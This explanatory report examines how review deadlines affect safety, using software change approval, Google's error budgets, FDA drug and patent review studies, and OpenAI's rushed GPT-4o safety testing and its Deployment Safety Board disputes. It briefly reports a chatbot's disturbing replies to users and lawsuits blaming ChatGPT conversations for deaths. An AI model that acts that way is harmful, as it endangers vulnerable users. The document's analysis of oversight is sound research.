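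Firms rush or skip some of the usual checks on emergency changes, yet these changes failed slightly less often than others, which is hard to reconcile with the view that shortening review always causes harm. The FCA suggested that an incident is often already open when an emergency change goes in, so a new fault may not be logged separately, and that staff may be more alert to risk. Emergency changes may also be narrower, since many repair one known fault. Some firms put almost 20% of their changes through the emergency route, against 3–5% across the sample. The FCA linked heavy use to old technology. A slow normal process could also lead to heavy use, because calling a change urgent lets it skip the queue.

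The FCA also scored the firms on how often their changes failed, how badly and for how long, and then looked for what the higher-scoring firms had in common. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better. So did firms whose change governance arrangements were more than a year old, though most firms in the sample had changed theirs within the past year.

The second result could mean that people need time to use a new review process well. Or a bad run of failures may have led firms to adopt the new arrangements, since firms told the FCA that they revisited their arrangements after major changes and after exercises to learn from mistakes. The result on frequent releases also has another possible explanation, because firms that released often had less old technology, and old technology makes any change harder. Firms that did more of their work in the "DevOps" style, where the people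 who write software also help to run it, had slightly higher failure rates, although the FCA thought the sample was too small to conclude anything from that.

### How slow approval can make releases riskier

The best-known case against approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme that grew out of surveys of software teams begun in 2013 and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. DORA found that teams needing approval from outside the team, whether from a board or a senior manager, delivered software less well. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

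DORA's explanation is that when approval is slow, finished changes pile up and the team releases them together. A large release disturbs the live system more than a small one, so it is more likely to break something. When it does, the company often adds another approval step, which delays changes further and makes the next release larger. DORA calls this a vicious cycle and says its data support the link from slow approval to large releases to more failures.

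Larger releases are more likely to contain a fault simply because they include more changes. In an invented example, a team finishes five changes each working day, and each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases daily, about 4.9% of its releases contain a serious fault. If it has to wait for a monthly board and releases 100 changes at once, 63% of its releases do. Either way, the team releases about one faulty change a month, and releasing daily leads to slightly more failed releases a month (0.98 on average, against 0.63).

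Small releases must therefore be better for other reasons. One is that engineers have fewer changes to check and undo when a release breaks, five for a daily release compared with 100 for a monthly one. Another is that changes released together can interfere with one another in ways nobody tested, and 100 changes can form 4,950 pairs. Both are good reasons to prefer small releases, but they mostly concern how quickly a team finds and repairs a fault after release.

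The example also exposes a weakness in the way DORA measures failure, which it now does with five measures in two groups.

| Group | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Lead time | Time from a finished piece of code to its release |
| Speed | Deployment frequency | How often the team releases |
| Speed | Recovery time | Time to recover from a release that failed |
| Instability | Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair |
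| Instability | Rework rate | Share of releases that the team had not planned and made because of an incident |

The change fail rate is the share of releases that fail, so larger releases raise it even if the code is no worse. The FCA counted incidents per change, which avoids some of this problem as long as firms don't record a large bundle of changes as a single change.

DORA has long reported that speed and stability go together. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) describes how the measures behind that claim have changed. In the first study, in 2014, the change fail rate didn't correlate significantly with the other three measures DORA used then. From 2015, DORA counted recovery time as a measure of stability, but it now counts it as a measure of speed. Some of the early agreement between speed and stability may therefore have come from recovery time, which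 reflects how well a team copes with failure more than how often it fails.

The more basic objection is that DORA relies on surveys, in which people describe their own teams at one moment. A bank with old systems and a nervous regulator is more likely to have an approval board, and so is a company that has just had a bad outage. If boards are most common where risk is highest, a board could prevent many failures and still leave its company with a failure rate no better than anyone else's. A survey could then find "no evidence of fewer failures" even if boards were useful. The vicious cycle that DORA describes, in which failures lead companies to add approvals, strengthens this objection.

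Still, the FCA and DORA used different methods, and both found that small, frequent releases are associated with fewer failures. Neither found that committee approval reduces failures. It is therefore reasonable to doubt the value of a board that meets late, knows little about the change and approves nearly everything, but these findings are weaker evidence against outside review that comes early and has enough time.

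DORA (2019) recommended that another engineer check each change while the team is still developing it, with automated tests to catch faults early. Most companies need such a check anyway, since rules often forbid people from approving their own work. DORA also recommended that approval boards focus on coordination and large decisions, including how much risk to accept in exchange for an earlier launch. It advised against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers who must look at everything have no time for the few changes that need careful thought. Even a company that keeps its old process can benefit from explaining it better, since DORA found that teams performed better when their members understood how changes get approved.

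### Google's error budget

Approval boards judge a release before it happens, while an *error budget* is based on what happened after earlier releases. Google introduced error budgets to settle a conflict between its product developers and its reliability engineers. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, the company judges developers mainly on how fast they ship and reliability engineers on whether the service stays up, so developers want to release constantly and reliability engineers want to slow down. Before error budgets, the balance between them could depend on who negotiated better.

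Product managers choose a target for how reliable the service should be, and the error budget is the amount of failure that target permits. Google's monitoring system, which belongs to neither side, measures the service's actual reliability. Developers may release while some of the budget remains. If they use it up, releases pause while people work on testing and on making the service more resilient.

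A service with an availability target of 99.9% may fail 0.1% of the time, so its error budget over 30 days is 43.2 minutes of downtime. Google usually counts failed requests instead, because a worldwide service is rarely down for everyone at once. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may fail 250 of them.

Suppose a bad release on the fourth day takes a service down for 30 minutes, which leaves 13.2 minutes in the budget. The team has another large change ready and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will cause a 20-minute outage. Under an ordinary schedule, the team might well take the chance. Under the budget, that outage would exceed the remaining time and stop every release that the team's colleagues are waiting for, so the developers have a reason to test for longer or split the change in two. Google describes such a team as "self-policing".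 In the terms of the previous section, the budget joins the delivery loop to the safety loop, because the team can keep releasing only while the service stays within its budget.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a short policy for an imaginary online game. If the game exceeds its error budget for the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget (about eight minutes of complete downtime for a 99.9% target), the team must investigate it and take on at least one top-priority task to remove the cause. Thurgood says the policy is meant to give teams permission to concentrate on reliability, not to punish them. He estimates that changes cause about 70% of outages, which is why halting them helps.

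Google also describes gentler versions, in which releases slow down as the budget runs low. Outages the developers didn't cause, such as a network failure, also count against the budget, on the principle that everyone shares responsibility for the service.

Error budgets have weak points, and Google mentions several of them. The reliability engineers must have the authority to stop launches, or the budget won't constrain them. In Thurgood's policy, disputes about the budget go to the chief technology officer, who may also care about the launch. A team struggling to launch features can also decide to loosen its reliability target. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than Google's business products because fast development mattered more there. That was an open and sensible choice for a video site, but it means release pressure can affect the target even when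 it can't affect a particular release.

An error budget that counts failed requests might also treat different kinds of failure alike. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. In the second case, Google says, it would be right to take the whole service down while engineers dealt with the problem.

Google doesn't compare teams that use error budgets with similar teams that don't, so the case for error budgets is mostly theoretical. That case would be weaker if teams often loosened their reliability target just before a freeze, or moved failures into categories that don't count against the budget.

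### AI-written code and the load on reviewers

All of these methods assume that reviewers can keep up with the code, and AI tools have made that harder. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less speed. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025 and found that 90% used AI at work. Those who relied on it more reported that more of their teams' releases went wrong, as in 2024, but that their teams released software faster.

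DORA's survey found no sign that instability did less damage where people used more AI, although some people argue that failures matter less if AI helps a team fix them quickly. Failed releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout. The survey is already a poor guide to current practice in one respect, because 61% of respondents had never let an AI agent work on its own.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes code piling up in front of manual security reviews and overwhelming checks that companies built for a slower pace. It calls the time people spend checking AI output the "verification tax". To help companies estimate costs, it gives an example with assumed figures, in which a team goes from 50 releases a year to 56 while its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Because the two increases multiply, the team releases 12% more often but has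 34% more failures, 3.36 a year instead of 2.5.

In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed comments that 1,110 Google engineers wrote in the third quarter of 2025. Many engineers spent the time AI saved them in writing code on checking it. Some of the burden also moved to colleagues, because an engineer can now produce a huge change in minutes but a colleague must still read every line. Baolin and Harvey suggest giving the writer AI feedback before the reviewer sees the change, keeping changes small, and asking whether automated tests could replace some human review. They warn that earlier survey questions may have prompted people to talk about code generation.

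Company records are consistent with the comments. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* relays an account by the technology site Ars Technica of a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, which used records from more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced AI coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and requests to add code to the product rose by 23%, but releases didn't rise by a statistically significant amount. The average request took 49% longer to get through. The share of staff who reviewed code grew by 14%, so if total staff numbers held steady, each reviewer faced about 8% more requests. Each request also drew 35% more comments, and the share of requests on which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled.

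Reviewers sent more code back and let the delay grow. A binding review stage should do this when the work it receives gets worse, even if a product manager would call it a bottleneck. The study can't show whether the code was worse, and AI agents wrote 23% of the review comments, so some of the extra objections may reflect stricter automated reviewers. But the figures don't suggest that reviewers simply approved the extra code without scrutiny.

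Two companies that sell tools for software teams report similar delays. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a CircleCI newsletter, draws on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Fewer builds were failing than at the start of the year, but most teams were still not shipping faster. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish trade report on LinearB data, found that changes written by AI agents wait more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best organisations, 79% of agents' changes made it into the product within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's changes. In weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' changes did. One cause was that nobody owned the agent's work, so nobody pressed for a decision.

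A company with a fixed launch date can't let the queue grow like this. If the number of changes to review goes up by half while the date and the number of reviewers stay the same, a reviewer who used to spend an hour on each change has 40 minutes. The result would then be a lower catch rate instead of the delay that Chen and Stratton measured, and a lower catch rate is much harder to see.

### What carries over to AI developers

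The software evidence applies most directly to an AI developer's routine work. Companies often adjust a chatbot's filters, instructions and tone, and many of the resulting faults are frequent, visible and easy to undo. A developer could release such an update to a small share of users first, which software engineers call *canarying*. It could also set an error budget for faults such as refusing harmless requests, and delay new features if the budget ran out.

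A new model is more like the FCA's major changes. The developer can't divide a training run into a hundred small releases, but it can widen access in stages, first to a few testers, then to some customers, then to everyone. Each stage gives reviewers evidence before the next. But a small trial can easily miss rare faults. If one user in a million would trigger a dangerous behaviour, a trial with 100,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a release to 10 million users would produce about ten cases. Someone who wants to misuse the model may also have no reason to reveal how until access is wide.

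DORA's doubts about outside approval apply less well to AI model releases. The decision to release a powerful model is the kind of choice between speed and risk that DORA would leave with a board. Peer review also works in software partly because an engineer who approves a colleague's bad change may have to repair it. If a model helps someone attack a hospital a year after release, the engineers who approved it may never hear of it. They also face the same launch date as the people whose work they checked. Reviewers from outside the team are therefore more useful here, provided they see the model early enough to understand it.

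Error budgets work poorly for severe harms because such harms are rare. If a service handles a million requests and may fail 1,000 of them, its engineers can track steadily and precisely how much of the budget they have used. Suppose that an AI developer instead decided to tolerate one catastrophe in 100 years, or a hundredth of a catastrophe per year. It would see no use of the budget until a catastrophe used up 100 years' worth at once, and freezing releases then would be too late to help.

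Testing before release can't supply the missing numbers either. If a tester runs *n* randomly chosen conversations and sees no dangerous answer, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the usual 95% limit). After 1,000 clean conversations, the rate could be 1 in 333, or about 30,000 dangerous answers a day for a product with 10 million daily conversations. Red teaming finds faults better than random sampling because the testers aim at likely weaknesses, but its results can't be used to estimate how often a fault would occur in ordinary use.

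Harm from a model is also slow to detect. An outage sets off an alarm within minutes, and DORA's change fail rate counts only releases that need immediate repair. If a developer updated its model every week and learned of a certain kind of harm after three months on average, about 13 updates would go out before the first warning. An error budget covering the past 30 days would look almost untouched throughout, and the developer would take this as permission to release faster.

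Withdrawing a release may not undo the harm it has caused. DORA rewards teams that recover quickly, which makes sense for outages, since a service that comes back after five minutes has done little damage. A company can withdraw a model just as fast, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied from it. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't withdraw it at all. Google's example of the leaked contacts shows that ordinary software can also cause harm that can't be undone, and Google doesn't treat such failures as something to budget for.

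A game company loses players and money when its game goes down, so it has decent reasons to choose a sensible reliability target by itself. An AI developer may have weaker reasons, because the victims of a serious misuse may never have been its customers. Google says that for safety-critical systems, the product's definition usually includes the tolerable risk, which doesn't have to be worked out with the people who want to ship the product.

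An AI developer could instead set a budget for warning signs, which are more common than disasters. It might stop releases when more than a set number of serious red-team findings remain open, or when more than a set share of attempts to bypass its safeguards succeed. This would give people focused on the launch date a reason to fix safety problems early, as the error budget does.

But the two budgets get their numbers in different ways. A web service's monitoring system counts every user request, whether or not the developers want to know about failures, while a red team finds faults only if somebody funds its testing. A team close to its limit could therefore stay under it, and improve its record, by testing less. To prevent this, the amount of testing would have to be fixed in advance, and people with no stake in the launch date would have to do it.

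The FCA's method may be easier to copy than Google's. The FCA could calculate how often boards rejected changes because it could ask firms for their records, and four additional firms gave it complete logs of a year's changes and incidents. A regulator with similar access to AI developers could count their delayed launches, a figure the companies seldom publish.

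## Deadlines in drug approval and patent examination

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Patent and Trademark Office give expert reviewers a set amount of time for each case. The limits for new drugs changed when Congress rewrote the law, and those for patents changed each time an examiner was promoted. Because the timing of these changes is known, researchers could compare hurried reviews with less hurried ones. The published records of AI developers don't allow this comparison.

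### The FDA's review clock

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends the FDA an application that can run to 100,000 pages. In the two decades before 1992, the agency had no time limit for reviewing it, and patients and drug companies complained about the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had 12 months to review an ordinary drug, a limit Congress cut to 10 months in 1997. It had six months for a "priority" drug, one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. The agency had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

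*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how review deadlines affected the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimated the rate at which the agency approved the drugs still waiting. The table gives the results for ordinary drugs as multiples of a common baseline rate.

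| Month of review | No deadline | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline. The month-10 peak is less distinct, since approvals were also common in month 13 and the drop just after month 10 wasn't statistically significant. The effect was sharpest for priority drugs, which the FDA approved about eight times as readily in month 6 as in month 4, and about twelve times as readily as in month 8. Once a drug was late, it no longer counted towards the agency's target, so the FDA had less reason to hurry.

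### Whether the last-minute approvals were worse

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that these last-minute approvals were less safe. They compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a black-box warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label.

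The FDA found mistakes in the data used by Carpenter and his colleagues. Carpenter published a correction that July, which KFF Health News described in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch" too, and he posted his raw data with a 151-page memo.

| Drugs approved 1993–2005 | Number | Severe safety problem, corrected | Severe safety problem, as first published |
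|---|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline | 88 | 15% | 14% |
| At other times | 226 | 5% | 3% |

Researchers usually express such a gap as an *odds ratio*. The odds of a problem were 15 to 85 for drugs near a deadline and 5 to 95 for the others, a ratio of about 3.4. The percentages first published give about 5.3. A few missing warnings made this large a difference because problems were rare. At the corrected rates, only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other had them.

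In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues tried to strengthen the evidence for the finding. Among 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007, they compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with the rest. They adjusted for disease, year, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. The ranges below are calculated from the standard errors they report.

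| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs near a deadline | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stopped selling a form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

These drugs also drew about 70% more safety alerts. The ranges are very wide, though. For withdrawals, the data are compatible with odds anywhere from about 50% higher to about thirty times as high near a deadline.

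Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied from the FDA's side in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added the variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and Lanthier had both signed the 2008 letter to the journal, so the critics had a reputation to defend, as did Carpenter. The critics also knew the FDA's records well.

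One plausible confounder is how hard a drug is to judge. If reviewers approve the straightforward drugs early and argue over the doubtful ones until the deadline, drugs approved at the last minute would have more safety problems even if nobody rushed. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reproduces the results of a later study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, which fit this explanation as well as they fit Carpenter's. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many, so short reviews were not in themselves the problem.

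In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) asked whether information from the FDA's review could have predicted boxed warnings and withdrawals after approval. Drugs that had priority status or already carried a boxed warning were at higher risk, but most other easily quantified information did not predict these events. They concluded that current review data might not be enough to avoid them. If so, extra weeks of review would have caught little. But a reviewer with more time might notice something that is hard to put into a database, so the result doesn't settle whether longer reviews would help.

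### Rushing when no rule requires it

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines when in the calendar year drugs are approved, rather than how far along they are in the review period. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.6% of drugs in December, more than twice the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the US, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia. No formal target explains this pattern; the FDA, for example, reports its output for a year that ends in September.

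Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harm than comparable drugs in both the US and Europe, though the American estimate is only borderline significant with all the controls included. The effect was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. A drug that is hard to review can easily end up being approved near its own deadline, but there is no obvious reason it would be approved in December. Cohen and colleagues checked the likely reasons and found that the December drugs were no more novel than others, and that companies didn't seem to time their applications to be due then. This makes the December study better evidence that haste itself does harm than the deadline studies are, although reports of harm are a rough measure, because doctors and patients report only some cases and can be wrong about the cause.

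The estimate of deaths is even rougher. About 77 drugs win approval each December in the US and EU, and a drug approved in another month collects about 1,200 reports on average. A 20% excess would mean about 18,500 extra reports. Roughly 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Cohen and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and they couldn't count the patients helped by quicker approval. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

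A reviewer can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurry leads to unsafe approvals because everybody can count approvals at once, whereas the harm takes years to appear, and because companies fight rejections. Carpenter and colleagues studied only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so their work can't show whether deadlines turned rejections into approvals. They suspect that the harm comes from mistakes in the details of an approval, such as the dose, permitted uses and warnings. The FDA settles many of these details at the end of its review, so a hurried reviewer can rightly approve a drug but attach the wrong conditions. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. The agency was also less likely to consult its outside advisers before approving a drug once it had deadlines.

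### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, mostly by searching for earlier inventions and publications that resemble it. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman report that examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, and suspect that this is too little. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who hasn't found a reason to reject it in the allotted time is supposed to grant the patent.

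The Patent Office expects its senior examiners to work faster. Each step up in pay cuts the hours per application by 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners from one promotion to the next, because those who stay and win promotion may differ from those who leave, which would make a comparison of senior with junior examiners unreliable. An examiner's temperament presumably doesn't change with a promotion, so a change in leniency afterwards needs another explanation.

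Frakes and Wasserman found that after these promotions examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports, from data on 1.4 million applications, that examiners at one of the highest grades had a grant rate 29% higher than those at a low one. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. If the office were granting 70 of every 100 applications, it would then grant 51, so more than a quarter of its current patents would have been granted because examiners lacked time. That estimate is an extrapolation, since nobody in the data had twice the time of the most junior examiners.

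Experience could also explain why examiners grant more patents after a promotion. Written Description (2014), a blog on patent law, describes earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat in which more experienced examiners granted more patents, apparently not just because the stricter ones had left. But experience builds up gradually, while the hours allowed per application drop on the day of a promotion, so a jump in grants at that point suggests that the shorter time is responsible. A promotion may also change other things on the same day, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work, and following one examiner through a career can't separate their effects from the effect of having less time.

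More grants also don't necessarily mean more mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average. If junior examiners with time to spare tend to invent objections, some of the extra grants are corrections. The drop in scrutiny makes this explanation less likely, because examiners who had become better at judging what to grant would have no particular reason to look less carefully.

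The patent study comes closest to measuring whether reviewers with less time catch less, which the invented example of a squeezed review assumed. In the patent study, the time limit changed examiners' decisions as well as how carefully they reviewed applications. Frakes and Wasserman later proposed giving examiners more time, but they also wanted to limit repeat applications for the same invention and change the office's fees, which can give it a financial reason to grant patents when money is short. More time alone wouldn't do much about applicants who can try again after a rejection.

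### When the reviewer works for the applicant

Unlike FDA reviewers, an AI developer's reviewers work for the company whose product they review, and their colleagues and chief executive want it released. A deadline probably puts more pressure on them than on a government official, though none of these studies tested that. The FDA does depend partly on the companies it regulates, since drug makers' fees paid for about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008. An AI developer's reviewers may also need less time to do the same job, because they can question the people who built the model and can often get a fault fixed within days.

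What happens when time runs out probably matters more than the deadline itself. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, however late the agency is, whereas a patent application goes through unless the examiner finds an objection. AI developers' written rules mostly resemble the FDA's, because somebody has to approve a release. But once a company has announced a launch date, its reviewers may, like patent examiners, have to find a reason to stop the release.

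A developer could copy the patent study by giving the same reviewers different amounts of time on similar models and counting the problems they find. Copying the drug study would be harder because it would take many releases. Carpenter had 314 drugs in his corrected data, and the dispute over them still depended on a few missing warnings. A company that released 20 models a year would need more than 15 years to collect as many cases.

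## OpenAI from 2022 to 2024: the Deployment Safety Board and the GPT-4o launch

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft began jointly reviewing new models before release. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and built products on its models. The review resembled the FDA's check on drugs, except that either company could release a model to the public.

### A safety board shared by two companies

According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go through a joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or its use in another product. Part of the board's job was to find out what a model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

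In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. That November, users in India reported disturbing replies from a Microsoft chatbot, according to *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023). Three months later Microsoft launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine, and within days users were sharing unsettling conversations with it. In one, with a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney.

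The Indian complaints may not have been about GPT-4. In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and that the lessons had helped with the new Bing. It is therefore unclear which model people were using in November 2022. If it was the early GPT-4, the trial exposed a fault before the wide release, as a small trial should. In that case, Microsoft had three months to act on the complaints, and the fault still reached the public.

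OpenAI's directors, who are separate from the safety board, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the India test among the red flags that led to the firing. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned to the job within days.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

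The second dispute over the safety board concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. As under Google's framework, someone had to judge whether a new version of an old model needed review. Outsiders know about the dispute mostly from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI.

Shortly before the firing, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In it, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about the safety board.

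Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he said that the screenshots in this part of the memo all came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he thought he knew at the time of the memo. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

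Murati's testimony, which the court heard in May 2026, is better evidence. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Under oath, she said this was not true. She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Peters doesn't name the model, but the story matches the one in Sutskever's memo.

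Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. An expert witness on nonprofit governance said that a board could not accept such conduct, if it had happened. Murati's testimony contradicts Molo's claim, and she is more believable than he is. She was in a position to know, and she had no obvious reason to make the episode look better than it was, since she was criticising Altman and now runs a competing company.

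It is harder to judge whether Altman lied, because he could have misunderstood what a lawyer told him. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the documents and every other important witness supported him, but she was defending his credibility in general. The verdict didn't resolve the matter, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case was also mainly about whether OpenAI's leaders had created a charitable trust and then violated it, as Fortune (2026) explains.

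If Murati is right, the safety board reviewed the model only because she doubted what her chief executive had told her and asked a colleague. A less suspicious executive would have let the model be released without review, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it. A signed note from the lawyer granting each exemption would have removed this risk with almost no effort.

### The GPT-4o launch

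In December 2023, a month after the firing, OpenAI announced the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that this version already let the directors reverse executives' decisions. OpenAI also promised regular drills to test the process against "the pressures of our business and our own culture", according to the Lokmat Times.

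The first big test of the new process was GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post described what happened in a July 2024 article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Its main sources, all anonymous, were three people familiar with the matter who feared retaliation and a member of the preparedness team who represented the company.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and the company invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The preparedness team then did its tests for catastrophic risks in a single week. Some staff complained, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

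The company's representative said a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He said he had warned leaders, including Murati, in April that time would be short. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. By his account, the team rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

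An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had done extensive internal and external testing, had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. The team's representative said, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

The fallback plan is the best part of OpenAI's defence, because it made a bad result much easier to act on. If tests had produced an alarming finding in the last week, OpenAI could have swapped the model and kept the date instead of cancelling the launch. As an invented example, suppose that a full set of tests catches 60% of dangerous models, but leaders act on only a quarter of the warnings because acting means cancelling an event. Leaders would then stop 15% of dangerous models. If rushed tests catch only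 40%, but leaders with a fallback act on three-quarters of the warnings, they would stop 30%. A hurried review with a good fallback could therefore stop more dangerous models than a thorough review without one.

The plan also makes the party look a little less damning, since OpenAI expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. But the plan could only help if the testers noticed a problem, and both they and the advisory group were short of time. It also depended on the earlier version being safe, and a dangerous ability might well have been present in both versions.

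Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, complained of a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, so the pattern he described must have predated GPT-4o. In the month of the launch, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, made up of its directors, to oversee major releases.

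### A poor process and a correct rating

OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4o's system card until August 2024, three months after the launch. In it, OpenAI rated the model's overall risk as medium, the highest level at which its rules then allowed a release. The medium rating came from persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI rated the risk as low in the other three areas, which were cyberattacks, biological threats and the ability to act autonomously.

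Nothing made public since then shows that these ratings were too low. OpenAI first treated a model as High risk in biology in July 2025, and that model was far more capable than GPT-4o. Many of the employees who objected to the rush had expected GPT-4o to pass. So OpenAI may have handled the review badly and still reached the right answer.

A correct verdict is weak evidence that the review works, though, and so is a clean safety record. If only 2% of models at this level were dangerous, a test that passed every model would still be right 98% of the time. The danger is in repeating the process with a more capable model, which is more likely to have something wrong with it, once staff are used to finishing in a week.

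The ratings also covered only the four areas of danger OpenAI had chosen to measure, and none of them included how months of daily conversation with the model might affect a lonely or suicidal person.

### The wrongful-death suits

Seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025 over deaths and mental health crises that families and users blame on ChatGPT. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), they allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They say Altman learned that Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o released a day earlier.

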